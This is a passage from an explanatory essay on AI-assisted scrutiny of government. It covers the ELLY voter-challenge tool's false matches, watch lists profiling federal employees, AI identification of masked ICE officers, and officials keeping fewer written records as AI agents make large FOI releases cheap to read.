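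The errors continued after the November 2026 midterms. In Forsyth County, Georgia, a Republican member of the election board used ELLY's data to challenge dozens of ballots, including four he suggested had come from dead people. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026), in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead*, found that all four were alive. The board rejected his challenges.

A voter can at least contest the decision that follows a formal challenge. Campaign Legal Center reports that Richards has advised activists to give their lists quietly to "friendly" election officials and to file challenges only with other officials. In June 2026 an investigator for Georgia's state election board sent one county about 220 registrations that ELLY had flagged, with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL". An official can thus give a weak finding authority that a private person could not.

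These voter challenges take little effort to send, but election staff have to process each one, and the voter may have to prove their right to vote. The Brennan Center found that some eligible voters learned they had been removed from the rolls only after the deadline to register again. Spending audits can also accuse innocent people, but a mistaken voter challenge can take away someone's right to vote before anybody corrects the mistake.

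The federal government can do the same matching with much better data. By May 2026 it had run at least 67 million registrations through its own databases, according to *Critics fear a midterm purge* (Hanna, 2026). Critics fear that this too will remove valid voters. If they are right, the consequences could be far larger than ELLY's, since the government doesn't have to persuade a county board to take its matches seriously.

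### Profiles of named employees

Scrutiny can also focus on government employees instead of what the government does. The American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group, has published "watch lists" of federal employees it wants removed from their jobs for allegedly promoting liberal ideas. One list gives employees' names, pictures, salaries and financial details, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Groups, DHS Respond, After Group "Targets" Employees on "Watch List"*.

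*Group Seeks to Purge ‘Subversive’ Federal Workers* (Goddard, 2025) cites a Reuters count of 175 people on the lists, most of them career staff with little or no public profile. A spokesman for the group told AFP that it had "simply reviewed public information" and that fears for the workers' safety were hypothetical. But a worker on one list said strangers had sent pizzas to some colleagues' homes, and took this as a message that someone knew where they lived. More than a dozen people on that list appeared to have deleted their LinkedIn profiles.

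There is no sign that the foundation needed AI. A person could assemble such a profile in a few hours, and an agent could do it in minutes for every employee of an agency. Even if each fact is lawfully public, the combined file can make someone easy to harass.

Opponents of the Trump administration use similar methods. Politico reported that an activist was using AI to identify masked officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The work was part of a campaign that had published the names of more than 100 ICE employees, including back-office staff. There is a stronger case for naming armed officers than clerks, since people can hardly complain about an officer they can't identify. Some Democrats want a law requiring ICE officers to identify themselves, but are uneasy about private groups using facial recognition to identify them, because it can pick the wrong person.

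ICE has responded with its own AI. In September 2026 The Intercept (2026) published details of a leaked staff email announcing a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" to help employees hide their identities from the public. The programme may protect staff from real threats, but it may also make it harder to find out who did what.

An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by starting from a decision instead of a person. The name of the official who approved a contract may matter to an audit of it, but the official's home, family and political posts almost never do.

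### Officials who write less down

Officials who expect hostile readers may also put less in writing. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he regretted it, partly because he thought governments need to discuss hard choices in confidence. In 2020 a senior Scottish official reminded colleagues in a group chat that their messages could be released under freedom of information law, and that they should know where the "clear chat" button was. The messages were made public at the UK's Covid inquiry in 2024.

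Cases like this show that some officials avoid writing things down, but not how common this is. When the House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012, it could not conclude with certainty that the law had made officials record less. The question is hard to settle because it concerns documents that were never written. Officials who avoid keeping records also have reason not to admit it, and ministers who dislike the law have reason to exaggerate the problem.

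AI agents could make officials more tempted to avoid leaving written records. Until recently, an official could assume that nobody would read 10,000 released emails closely. At 400 tokens per email, Claude Fable 5.2 can read them all for about $32, and a careless joke in one of them could become a headline. Some officials will respond by phoning instead of writing, or by turning off software that transcribes their meetings.

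Officials also have reasons to keep writing things down. Written records protect them against false accusations, as when contract files confirmed the Pentagon's account of a contract that DOGE claimed to have cancelled. Large organisations can't work for long without written records.

FOI laws cover only records that exist, so they don't solve this problem. Separate US federal law requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, but a requester who receives nothing can't easily tell a missing record from one that nobody made. An agent could check whether a council's published minutes became shorter after an embarrassing disclosure. But the minutes might be shorter only because the meetings were, and the agent couldn't count decisions officials made by phone.
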